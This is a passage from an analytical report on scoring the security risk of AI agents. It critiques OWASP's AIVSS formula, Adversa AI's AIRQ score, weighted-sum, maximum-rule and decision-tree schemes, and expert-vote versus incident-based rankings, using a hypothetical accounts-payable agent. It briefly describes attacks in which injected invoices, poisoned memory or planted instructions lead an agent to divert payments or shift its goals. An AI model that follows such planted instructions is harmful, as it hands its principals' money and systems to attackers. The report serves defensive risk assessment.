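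It isn't clear how strictly Adversa AI's study limited the scores of closed-source agents. Its evidence table allows up to 2 of the 3 points per defence for detailed vendor documentation, but its list of limitations sets a maximum of 1 for closed-source agents with unverifiable controls. An agent needs 7 points across the five defences to count as well defended, so a closed-source agent could qualify with 2 points per defence (10 in total) but not with 1 (5 in total). The study's best-known finding, that only 11 percent of agents are both capable and well defended, therefore depends partly on how much vendors disclose.

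The sources also contradict each other on execution isolation, which means confining an agent so that it can't reach the rest of a computer or network. Neelou and colleagues call it one of the least verifiable defences, while Adversa AI says it can score isolation with high confidence because the architecture is verifiable.

Scrutiny also affects the attack surface score. Neelou and colleagues advise readers to treat a clean record as "unexamined, not safe", but the formula produces a lower score for an agent with no published flaws. Suppose two agents both start at 2 out of 4 on every attack factor and both have the trifecta. The one nobody has studied scores 4.8 out of 10, the minimum for an agent with the trifecta. If researchers have demonstrated an attack on every factor of the other, it gets an extra point on each and scores 6.0. The threshold for a large attack surface is 5, so the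 difference in scrutiny puts the two agents in different quadrants.

#### Why the combined score doesn't rank danger

Adversa AI combines the three dimensions as follows:

AIRQ score = *B* × (*A* × *D* / 7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

*A* is the attack surface and *B* the blast radius, each from 1 to 10, and *D* is the defence total, from 0 to 15. When *D* is 7, *B* is multiplied by 1, so the score equals the blast radius. A higher score is supposed to be better. Adversa AI recommends reading 6 or more as "Minimal Risk" and anything below 3 as "Critical Risk". Of two agents with 7 defence points, one with a blast radius of 8 would therefore be labelled minimal risk and one with a blast radius of 2 critical risk, although the first could do far more damage.

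Adversa AI presents the score as how much risk appetite an agent supports, so a capable agent scores higher when it is also well defended. That may help a buyer who wants a powerful product, but a security team that used the labels to decide what to fix first could start with a nearly harmless agent.

The blast radius score is more useful on its own, but its weights are better suited to agents that run code than to agents that spend money. Unapproved actions such as purchases can contribute at most 1.5 of the 10 points. Code execution, file access and credentials make up half the weight, and all three also appear in the definition of the tool execution factor on the attack side. This overlap helps explain why Neelou and colleagues found that tool execution accounts for 76 percent of the variation in blast radius.

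### What a fix costs

Neelou and colleagues say they order their recommendations by risk reduction relative to effort, but they don't give costs. The company can do the calculation for its own agent. Suppose it has a fix for each of its three problems that would halve the chance of a loss:

| Problem | Cost of fix | Expected monthly loss removed | Removed each month per dollar spent | Months to recover the cost |
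|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected invoice | $40,000 | $2,000 | $0.05 | 20 |
| Poisoned memory | $5,000 | $1,500 | $0.30 | 3.3 |
| Duplicate payment | $1,000 | $750 | $0.75 | 1.3 |

The same estimates now support three different orders:

| Ranked by | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if it happens | Poisoned memory | Injected invoice | Duplicate payment |
| Expected loss | Injected invoice | Poisoned memory | Duplicate payment |
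| Risk removed per dollar | Duplicate payment | Poisoned memory | Injected invoice |

The last ranking is usually the best guide to which fixes to pay for. The two cheaper fixes together cost $6,000 and remove $2,250 of expected loss a month, more than the $40,000 fix does. But the poisoned memory's expected loss of $3,000 a month doesn't reflect the possibility of bankruptcy. A company that couldn't survive a $600,000 loss has good reason to deal with the poisoned memory first, even though fixing duplicate payments offers a better return.

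The ranking by expected loss is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates. If the chance of poisoned memory were 0.7 percent instead of 0.5, its expected loss would be $4,200 and it would rank above the injected invoice. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a rare event that precisely. The ranking by risk removed per dollar is less sensitive in this example, because the chance of poisoned memory would have to exceed 1.25 percent before the memory fix ranked above the fix for duplicates.

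Even so, working down that list can waste a budget. With $45,000, the company would buy the two cheaper fixes and have $39,000 left, $1,000 too little for the third. If it skipped the duplicate-payment fix, it could afford the other two and remove $3,500 a month instead of $2,250. However, the invoice fix takes 20 months to pay for itself, so it may not be worth buying if the company expects to replace the agent next year.

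The price of a fix also leaves out the work it creates. If an employee whose time costs $60 an hour had to spend 10 minutes approving each of the 20 daily payments, the approvals would cost $200 a day, or $4,000 over 20 working days. Even if the employee caught every injected invoice, this would equal the expected loss prevented, so the approvals would save money only if they prevented other losses too.

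A partial fix may be enough. Neelou and colleagues estimate that sandboxing, which confines the code an agent runs, cuts the remaining risk of tool-using agents by a factor of about 2.6, and that stronger isolation in the cloud or a container cuts it by a factor of about 6. By these estimates, sandboxing removes 62 percent of the risk, and the stronger isolation removes only another 22 percentage points. The estimates come from the study's scores, not from incidents, so they are weak evidence for the exact percentages, but a company should still price the two steps separately.

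One fix can also reduce the risk from several findings. MITRE's 2011 list came with "Monster Mitigations" meant to reduce or eliminate whole groups of weaknesses. For the accounts-payable agent, the $40,000 fix might be a payment system that independently checks each destination account. If it halved the risk from poisoned memory as well as from injected invoices, it would cut the risk by $3,500 a month and pay for itself in about 11 months instead of 20. The separate memory fix would then cut the risk by only $750 a month, half as much as it would have alone, so the company would need to re-rank the remaining fixes after each purchase.

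## Combining the factors into one score

The company could rank its three problems in dollars because it had estimates of each one's chance and cost. Few teams have such estimates, so most published schemes start from ratings such as "partial" or "High" and use a rule to turn them into one number or label. The choice of rule matters because the same agent can be in the top tier under one published rule and in the bottom tier under another.

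### The AIVSS formula

AIVSS starts with a finding's CVSS base score and adds to it based on ten properties of the agent, which OWASP calls amplification factors. The assessor scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows how an assessor might score the accounts-payable agent, assuming it remembers suppliers between sessions.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
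| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account | 0.5 |
| Language | Takes structured inputs only | Uses language to find and answer things, not to act | Plans and calls tools on the strength of ordinary language | 1 |
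| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Bases decisions on broad signals | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same output | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Full record of why it acted | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 1 |
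| Identity | One fixed account | A few limited switches | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex group | 0 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 0 |

The factors for this agent add up to 5.5. The rest of the calculation has two formulas:

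AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the uplift. The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the base score and the top of the scale, so the uplift can raise the score to 10 but not above it. The threat multiplier, which reflects whether an exploit exists, is 0.97 by default. The mitigation factor is 1.00 when controls are weak or absent, 0.83 when they are partial and 0.67 when they are strong. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place.

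In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker plants instructions in a public-facing agent that can generate and run code, and the agent infects internal systems. The CVSS base score is 9.4 and the factors add up to 9.0, so

AARS = 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52

and the AIVSS score is 9.9. In the example of goal manipulation, an attacker slowly shifts the aims of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is only 2.1 and the factors add up to 6.5, so

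AARS = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

and the AIVSS score is 7.1. More than two-thirds of that score comes from the agent's properties.

Suppose the assessor gives the invoice attack a base score of 7.0. The uplift is 3.0 × 0.55 × 0.97, or 1.6, so the AIVSS score is 8.6, which is High.

These formulas are from version 0.8. OWASP revised the quantitative model after version 0.5, using more than 1,000 public comments, and expects to revise it again. Scores should therefore be recorded with the version used.

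### What the formula does to a ranking

OWASP's ten worked examples all assume no mitigation. The last two columns show what the same examples would score with partial and strong mitigation.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | Partial mitigation | Strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
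| Access control | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

Three of the ten examples are Critical on CVSS, three are High, three Medium and one Low, while on AIVSS seven are Critical and three High. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so seven examples tie for top priority, including one that CVSS rated Medium. A team that followed this instruction would know less about what to fix first than one that used the CVSS bands.

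The uplift barely changes the order of findings in the ten examples, although OWASP claims it can reshuffle them significantly. Cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places, and the tie between orchestration and tool misuse breaks. Both changes happen inside the Critical band, where users are supposed to ignore them. Larger changes are possible in principle. For example, a flaw with a base score of 5.0 would score 9.4 in an agent with a factor sum of 9, while a flaw with a base score of 7.5 would score 8.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 2.

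The examples may be unrepresentative, since every agent in them has a factor sum of at least 6.5. The ranking would change more at a company with a mixture of simple and powerful agents. But if the ten factors describe the agent itself, all findings for one agent have the same factor sum. AIVSS would then rank those findings in the same order as CVSS, as long as they also have the same threat multiplier and mitigation factor.

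The scores are high because the uplift closes a share of the gap between a flaw's base score and 10, so the mildest flaws gain the most. In an agent with a factor sum of 8, every unmitigated flaw with a base score of 5.4 or more becomes Critical. Even a base score of 0.0, which CVSS gives to a flaw with no impact, would become 7.8. OWASP describes an agent's properties as a "force multiplier", but the formula doesn't multiply the flaw's severity, since multiplication would leave a score of 0.0 unchanged.

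When the uplift is much larger than the base score, as with goal manipulation, OWASP recommends restricting the agent and warns that patching the flaw won't lower the score much. This is true under the formula, where cutting the base score from 2.1 to 0 would lower the result only from 7.1 to 6.3. But if a patch removed the flaw, there would be no finding left to score. The advice is still sensible for prompt injection, because nobody has a patch that reliably removes it.

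Restricting the agent barely lowers the score when the base score is high. One full factor is worth 0.097 times the gap between the base score and 10, which is 0.77 points at a base score of 2.1 and 0.06 points at 9.4. In the tool misuse example, requiring a person to approve every action would reduce the autonomy factor from 1 to 0 and the score from 9.92 to 9.87. Both round to 9.9. The assistant in the goal manipulation example has an autonomy score of 0.5, so removing its autonomy would lower the result by 0.38, to 6.7, which is Medium. Human approval therefore lowers the score least where a successful attack would do the most damage, unless the assessor also changes the base score or the mitigation factor.

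The formula gives all ten factors the same weight, although OWASP doesn't regard them as equally important. A separate table in the document identifies the factors that matter most for each category, but the formula doesn't use it. For untraceability, the table lists opacity, identity and non-determinism. In the worked example, these three contribute 2.5 of the 6.5 points, and the other 4.0 come from factors such as tools and autonomy.

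It is also unclear which system the factors describe. In the impersonation example, an attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, and the autonomy, tools and opacity scores all describe the attacker's deepfake agent. A company can't reduce that agent's autonomy as it could its own agent's. In the supply chain example, opacity gets a 1 because the malicious library is hard to tell from the real one.

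Some scores also fit the rubric poorly. The goal manipulation example gives self-modification a full point because the assistant "updates its own goal state", but the rubric gives 0.5 to an agent that can change only its own prompts or settings. That half-point difference would lower the example's total from 7.1 to 6.7 and its rating from High to Medium.

### The mitigation factor

Mitigation, a single judgement with three possible answers, affects the score far more than any amplification factor. Strong mitigation lowers the tool misuse score from 9.9 to 6.6. The step from partial to strong accounts for 1.6 points of that, about 27 times the effect of removing all the agent's autonomy. Because no score can exceed 10 before mitigation, no finding can exceed 8.3 with partial mitigation or 6.7 with strong mitigation. Strong mitigation therefore rules out the High and Critical bands, whatever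 the flaw.

OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", yet 6.6 is well below the base score of 9.4. The last step can lower the result below the base score, so the base score is not a floor for the final result. Lowering it this way is still reasonable, since CVSS's own Environmental metrics can do the same.

The lowest value of the factor is harder to justify. OWASP sets it at 0.67, arguing that no control can eliminate the extra risk from an agent's properties. That would be a reason to preserve part of the uplift, but the factor applies to the whole score. In the tool misuse example, it removes 3.3 points, although the uplift was only 0.5. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that its designers agreed on, to be calibrated once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

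To count as strong, a control must be effective, validated and consistently enforceable. Where possible, it should also block the action if the control itself fails. Suppose the company requires a signature on payments to new accounts and confirms by testing that this can't be bypassed. The invoice attack no longer works, but the finding still scores 5.8. A different control that stopped nine attacks in ten might get the same 0.67 multiplier from a generous assessor, or 0.83 and a score of 7.1 from a strict one. Neither score measures how often money would still reach a thief.

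### Sums and products of ordinal ratings

OWASP acknowledges that AIVSS scores are ordinal. A difference between 6.8 and 7.2 matters because it crosses a band boundary, while 9.4 and 9.7 should be treated as the same. The decimals come from the arithmetic and do not show how precise the assessment is. These warnings concern how people use a finished score, but the same problem arises earlier, when the assessor adds up the ten factors.

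Adding the factor scores assumes that each step up in a factor adds the same amount of risk. Going from no memory to session memory would have to add as much risk as going from session memory to permanent memory, or as letting the agent act alone in production. Nobody has measured whether these steps are equal. The value 0.5 only means "more than none and less than full".

The value given to partial strength can decide which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent has four factors at full strength and none of the other six, so its sum is 4.0. Another has nine factors at partial strength, worth 0.5 each, so its sum is 4.5 and it ranks higher. If partial strength were worth 0.4 instead, the three levels would stay in the same order, but the second agent's sum would be 3.6 and it would rank lower.

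Multiplication has the same weakness, since renumbering a factor's levels can change the ranking. If impact is scored from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5, an agent with an impact of 6 and an autonomy of 4 gets 24, and one with an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 3 gets 27. If the five autonomy levels are numbered 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 instead, the first agent gets 30 and the second still gets 27, so their order reverses.

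The objection doesn't apply when one agent scores at least as high as another on every factor, because it will then rank at least as high however anyone numbers the levels. The numbering can change the ranking when each agent scores higher than the other on some factor, which is also when people most want a formula to decide. CVSS's designers partly avoided this problem by asking experts to compare whole combinations of ratings and building the scale from their answers. OWASP's team could do the same with descriptions of whole agents.

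The best-known criticism of this kind of scoring concerns risk matrices, which are grids of likelihood against severity. Louis Anthony Cox, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10 percent. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than guessing when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

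The company's three problems follow that pattern. Suppose it rates a monthly chance as 1 if it is below 1 percent, 2 if it is from 1 to 10 percent, and 3 if it is higher. It rates a loss as 1 if it is below $50,000, 2 if it is from $50,000 to $500,000, and 3 if it is higher, then multiplies the two ratings. The injected invoice scores 4 (2 × 2). Poisoned memory (1 × 3) and duplicate payments (3 × 1) both score 3, although one has an expected loss of $3,000 a month and the other $1,500.

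The matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. A problem with a 1.1 percent chance of costing $55,000 has an expected loss of $605 and scores 4, while one with a 90 percent chance of costing $45,000 has an expected loss of $40,500 and scores only 3.

One response is to keep the matrix and change its axes. *Improving Risk Matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each category covers losses or chances a fixed number of times larger than the one before. If every step is tenfold, adding the two category numbers corresponds to multiplying the chance by the loss, though two risks with the same total can still differ by almost a hundredfold. Another defence is that teams use matrices to sort an unmanageable list and start a discussion, not to compare every pair. This justifies using a matrix for a first pass, but not funding one repair over another because it scored 4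 and the other scored 3.

### Rules that let a low rating offset a high one

Several other schemes for agents don't start from CVSS. They mostly rate whole systems, so they can also cover failures that involve no attacker.

A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine the factors. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, rate a system from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and policy mutability (how often the system's way of making decisions changes during use). Each institution chooses weights that add up to 1. A total of 2.5 or more provisionally triggers mandatory controls, such as monitoring for drift and a kill switch.

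Suppose the company uses equal weights and rates the accounts-payable agent 3 for autonomy, 3 for reversibility because it can't recall its payments, 2 for blast radius, and 2 for mutability because its model changes occasionally. The weighted score is 2.5, just enough to trigger the controls. If the model never changed, mutability would be 1 and the score would be 2.25, so the controls would not apply, even though a diverted payment would be just as hard to recover.

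That calculation assumes that a 3 for reversibility means "cannot be undone". Aldridge and Krawciw don't apply the scale consistently. They give an agent that blocks suspected fraud a 1 for reversibility because a wrongly declined payment can't be undone, but they give a self-updating trading agent a 2 to 3, although a firm can unwind a bad position at a cost. Since the rating adds to the total, irreversible harm makes the fraud agent look safer. With equal weights, it scores 2.0 to 2.5 and the trading agent scores 2.5 to 2.75. If 3 meant "cannot be undone" for both agents, the fraud agent would score 2.5 to 3.0 and rank above the trading agent, which would score 2.25 to 2.5.

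The paper also includes a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, whose reported assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks in July 2026. The fund gets 1 for both autonomy and mutability because people chose its investments, but 3 for blast radius and 2 to 3 for reversibility. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a score built only on autonomy and mutability would make the fund look too safe. The full score has the same problem with equal weights, since it is at most 2.0. Reversibility and blast radius would need three-quarters of the total weight to raise that maximum to 2.5. The fund is not an AI agent, and the controls that the threshold triggers wouldn't have suited it, so its low score isn't a failed prediction. But an AI agent with the same ratings would get the same low score.

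Weights can be hard to judge by eye. Aldridge and Krawciw claim that a news-trading strategy needs the mandatory controls under any weighting that gives material weight to blast radius or vendor dependence. Vendor dependence isn't one of the four dimensions. Even with the highest ratings they give the strategy (3 for blast radius and 2 for the other three dimensions), it reaches 2.5 only if blast radius gets at least half the weight.

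Narayanan and Nagaraj combine a product with a sum. Their materiality score, which decides how closely a bank should govern an agent, is

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

*I* is impact from 1 to 10, *A* is autonomy from 1 to 5, and *T* is the total weight of the agent's tools, capped at 20. A score of 28.5 or more puts the agent in Tier 1, the highest, and a score below 15.2 puts it in Tier 3, the lowest.

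The cap keeps a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One agent in the simulation indexes documents with 60 read-only tools, each with a weight of 0.5. Its impact is 2 and its autonomy is 1. Adding the tool weights to the product of impact and autonomy would give 32, close to the scores of agents that trade. With the tool total capped at 20, the weighted score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, and the agent stays in the lowest tier.

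Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that tool breadth alone can never raise an agent's tier. Their formula supports only a narrower claim, that tools can't raise an agent out of the lowest tier when its impact and autonomy contribute almost nothing. An agent with an impact of 5, an autonomy of 4 and no tools scores 12.0, which is Tier 3. The same agent with 40 read-only tools scores 20.0, which is Tier 2.

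Because the formula multiplies impact by autonomy, low autonomy can offset high impact almost entirely. If a person approves every action, the score can't exceed 0.6 × 10 + 8 = 14, so even an agent that could do the greatest possible harm falls in the lowest tier. If a person only reads the agent's logs once a day, the limit is 26, still short of Tier 1. The accounts-payable agent, with an impact of 8, an autonomy of 3 and tools weighing 6.5, scores 17.0 and falls in the middle. Whether this is reasonable depends on how good the human checks are, which the formula doesn't measure.

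Nagaraj and Lee's formula calculates expected harm as probability times severity times blast radius. It also lets one value offset another, since halving the probability and doubling the blast radius gives the same result. This is valid here because probabilities, dollars and numbers of payments have a true zero and equal steps. If the invoice attack has a 2 percent chance each month of diverting 20 payments, and each costs $7,000 after likely recoveries, the expected harm is 0.02 × $7,000 × 20, or $2,800 a month.

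The drawback is that somebody has to estimate the 2 percent, and if the true figure is 0.2 percent, the answer is ten times too high. A rating of "medium" for likelihood can be just as wrong, but the error is harder to see. The product is still the better choice whenever the risks differ by a larger factor than the inputs could be off by.

### Taking the highest rating

TrustX ARC instead puts an agent in the top tier, here called Tier 3, if it rates High on any of the twelve dimensions or has the highest level of autonomy. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one.

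In their example, a decision-support system's twelve ratings, each from 1 to 3, average 1.42, which is below the 1.5 that is supposed to separate low risk from medium. But the system handles regulated data, which rates a 3, so it goes into the top tier with a fully autonomous agent whose average is 2.33.

The average never changes an agent's tier under Liu and colleagues' rule, although they keep it to distinguish low risk from medium. An agent is in Tier 1 only if all twelve ratings are 1, so the average there is always 1. A single 2 is enough for Tier 2, and a single 3 is enough for Tier 3.

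Such a rule puts 99 percent of the 531,441 possible combinations of twelve ratings in Tier 3, the top tier. Of the rest, 4,095 are in Tier 2 and one is in Tier 1. Real agents don't spread evenly over the combinations, but four of the seven sample profiles are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code for a developer to accept is in Tier 2.

Liu and colleagues consider the objection that this rule is too restrictive and could discourage useful products. They reply that early warnings encourage developers to build in safeguards, which helps products last. That may be true of an agent's first High rating. But if an agent has three High ratings, its developers get no credit for fixing two of them, so they have little reason to start unless they can fix all three.

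### Ranking with a decision tree

A decision tree combines the factors without arithmetic. The analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions, and a table lists the result for every combination of answers. The best-known version for software flaws is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. A company that uses SSVC to decide when to install a patch considers factors such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and how exposed the system is, and the result ranges from deferring the patch to installing it immediately.

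OWASP is working on an SSVC method for agents, to be used alongside AIVSS. One part of it appears in *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, a draft from CERT/CC, the institute's centre for coordinating the disclosure of software flaws. The draft sorts agents into three levels: Copilot, for heavily constrained assistants; Specialist, for agents with significant autonomy in a defined domain; and Prime Mover, for agents with broad autonomy that can direct other systems. Its questions cover how much the agent can do, how much it adapts to its surroundings, and how well people can predict and check its behaviour.

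| Environment and predictability | Constrained power | Capable | High leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, verifiable | Copilot | Copilot | Specialist |
| Isolated, uncertain | Copilot | Specialist | Specialist |
| Isolated, opaque | Specialist | Specialist | Prime Mover |
| Connected, verifiable | Copilot | Specialist | Specialist |
| Connected, uncertain | Specialist | Specialist | Specialist |
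| Connected, opaque | Specialist | Specialist | Prime Mover |
| Pervasive, verifiable | Specialist | Specialist | Prime Mover |
| Pervasive, uncertain | Specialist | Specialist | Prime Mover |
| Pervasive, opaque | Prime Mover | Prime Mover | Prime Mover |

With the table, nobody has to decide how much memory matters relative to autonomy. Someone who disagrees with a result can dispute a specific cell, which is much easier than disputing a weight of 0.6. A worse answer to any question also never lowers the level.

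Individual cells are still open to dispute. An agent with constrained power that is pervasive and opaque counts as a Prime Mover, although CERT/CC defines constrained power as a limited ability to act and a Prime Mover as having broad autonomy. The accounts-payable agent remembers suppliers and keeps partial logs, so it seems to belong in the "connected, uncertain" row, where every agent is a Specialist regardless of how much it can do. None of the questions covers the money or data at stake, so the level can't replace an estimate of impact.

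The table also grows quickly with each added factor. Three questions with three answers each need 27 cells, but AIVSS's ten factors would need 59,049, too many for anyone to review, so a tree has to merge or drop factors. Of the 27 cells here, 16 have the same level, Specialist. CERT/CC intends the level for a whole system and recommends reassessing it after major changes, so making finer distinctions between individual findings requires other questions.

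### One control under six rules

The rules differ most clearly in how they treat a change. Suppose a person must now approve every payment the accounts-payable agent makes, and approves one in ten of the fraudulent ones.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIVSS, base score 7.0, no mitigation credit | 8.6, High | 8.3, High |
| Aldridge and Krawciw, equal weights | 2.5, controls mandatory | 2.0, controls optional |
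| Narayanan and Nagaraj | 17.0, middle tier | 7.4, lowest tier |
| Probability × severity × blast radius | $2,800 a month | $280 a month |
| TrustX ARC | Top tier | Top tier, if the bank counts as a third-party system |
| CERT/CC | Specialist | Specialist |

An AIVSS assessor who also recorded the approval as a strong mitigation would get 5.6, so that result depends on a separate judgement of the approver's reliability. The expected-harm figure uses the one-in-ten error rate directly. The materiality score would be 7.4 even if the approver passed everything, because it counts the approval regardless of what it achieves. TrustX ARC and the decision tree are too coarse to reflect the change, so they are poor tools for deciding whether to pay for an approver, though a company could still use them to decide which agents need a closer look.

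## Ranking by expert vote and by incident records

The scoring rules rate one finding or one system at a time, so they can't show whether tool misuse is generally worse than memory poisoning. To rank whole categories, OWASP has asked experts which ones are worst and, more recently, has also counted how often each one appears in public records.

### The experts behind the agentic Top 10

OWASP (2025) says its Top 10 for Agentic Applications took over a year to develop, with input from more than 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. A review board with members from bodies such as NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute also evaluated the list.

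The announcement describes no vote, scoring rule or weights. It doesn't explain why goal hijack comes first and rogue agents last, or even state that the numbers reflect severity. The contributors may well have voted, but a reader can't tell whether goal hijack won easily or by a single vote. These omissions matter much more to a company that funds defenses in the order of the list than to one that uses it as ten things to check.

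### Three orders for the same ten risks

In December 2025, OWASP surveyed contributors on the relative severity of the ten AIVSS risks. Respondents ranked access control violation first, closely followed by insecure interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. They ranked cascading failures and untraceability low. OWASP describes the results in prose, without an average for each risk, so the last column below ranks the risks in the order OWASP mentions them.

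| AIVSS risk | Place in the list | Place by formula score | Place in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Access control violation | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Cascading failures | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Orchestration | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Identity impersonation | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Memory manipulation | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Critical systems | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Supply chain | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Untraceability | 9 | 9 | 9 |
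| Goal manipulation | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If *d* is the difference between a risk's two places and *n* is the number of risks, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The squared differences in rank between the formula and the survey add up to 150, so their correlation is 1 − 900/990, or 0.09. (Supply chain and access control both round to 9.7, and treating them as tied gives 0.13.) The listed order also has a correlation of 0.09 with the survey, but 0.71 with the formula. Two unrelated orderings of ten items would have a correlation further from zero than about 0.65 only one time in twenty.

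OWASP says it lists the risks by "expert-assessed severity", but the list resembles the formula scores and not the one expert survey that OWASP describes. Perhaps whoever wrote the worked examples chose more severe ones for the risks near the top.

The low correlation is weak evidence against the formula because each score describes one example rather than a whole category, and the goal manipulation example is mild. OWASP says the survey's respondents worried about irreversible effects on production infrastructure, financial systems and safety controls. If OWASP had scored a hijacked agent with full control of such a system, goal manipulation could have ranked first by formula. The correlation with the survey would then have been 0.39, with every other example unchanged.

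OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", but the respondents were the project's own contributors. OWASP also reports that the average scores of the ten risks spread over only 31 percent of the possible range, and takes this as support for its view that the risks are tightly interdependent. Disagreement among respondents could also produce a narrow spread, because a risk that half of them rank first and half rank tenth has the same average as one that everybody ranks in the middle.

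The significance of the spread depends on how many people answered the survey, and OWASP doesn't give that number in its account. If each respondent ranked the risks from 1 to 10, the average ranks could differ by up to nine places, and 31 percent of that range is 2.8 places. Eleven people answering at random would typically produce a spread that wide, while 100 would produce one of about 0.9 places. So the result could be good evidence of a shared opinion or close to noise.

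On the same assumption, access control can't have been everyone's first choice. If it had been, its average rank would be 1 and the other nine risks would average 6, a spread of at least five places. For the spread to stay within 2.8 places, access control's average rank can have been no better than about third. These calculations wouldn't apply if the respondents rated each risk's severity separately.

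### How the 2026 list combines votes with incidents

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for applications built on language models, whether or not they are agents. The August 2026 edition is the first to use incident data. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes the method. The edition's two leaders ran this analysis before publication, and it isn't an official OWASP document.

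On its page for the list, OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts. But Lambros and Wilson put the number of people who answered the survey at about 29. Those respondents scored 20 candidate risks by importance. The incident ranking took more steps:

1. The team collected 7,714 records from public databases, of which 6,639 had usable labels.
2. Three language models read each record and assigned it to a candidate risk.
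3. A human reviewer judged 1,200 records, to estimate how often the labels were right and how many cases the models missed.
4. A statistical model used these error rates to correct the counts.

The team then put the votes and the corrected incident rates on a common scale and added them, weighting the votes at 0.75 and the incident rates at 0.25.

The correction can be large. For weaknesses in vector stores, which are databases that let a model search documents by meaning, only 13 percent of the labels were right. If the models gave 100 records that label, about 13 would belong there. If the models had also missed half of the real cases, the true number would be about 26. Wrong labels inflate a count, and only missed cases are a reason to raise it, so Lambros and Wilson are wrong to write that a low share of correct labels calls for a large upward correction.

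The reviewer's judgements are uncertain. One person, the project's author, made all 1,200. He disagreed with the models' consensus on 75 percent of the records before seeing their answers, but overruled it on only 553, or 46 percent, after seeing them. He apparently switched to the models' answer on nearly 350 records, so the answer key used to grade the models may include some of their mistakes.

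About 38 percent of the reviewed records fit none of the 20 risks. Lambros and Wilson say in one place that the models set aside 2,394 such records, but in another that their base classifier gives every record a category. This leaves unclear how many irrelevant records the counts include, though Lambros and Wilson argue that the ranking holds despite the error.

The two rankings hardly agree. Lambros and Wilson measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They get 0.20, with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. These five risks differ most:

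| Risk | Place by vote, out of 20 | Place by incidents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4 to 18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Exploitation of tool interfaces | 7 | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1 to 5) |
| Weaponised use of language models | 17 | 8 (3 to 15) |

Memory poisoning and tool interfaces matter especially for agents. Lambros and Wilson think these threats are too new to have left many incident records, and that expert judgment should take precedence for new threats. This approach is reasonable for a list meant to warn people, but records would also be scarce if attackers had found easier methods.

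### Why the vote kept three-quarters of the weight

According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project's leaders gave the vote more weight than the incident records because the list is produced by consensus and one noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' judgement. Lambros and Wilson add that the records miss some risks more than others and agree only weakly with the vote. The last point is circular, because weak agreement is as much a reason to doubt the vote as the records.

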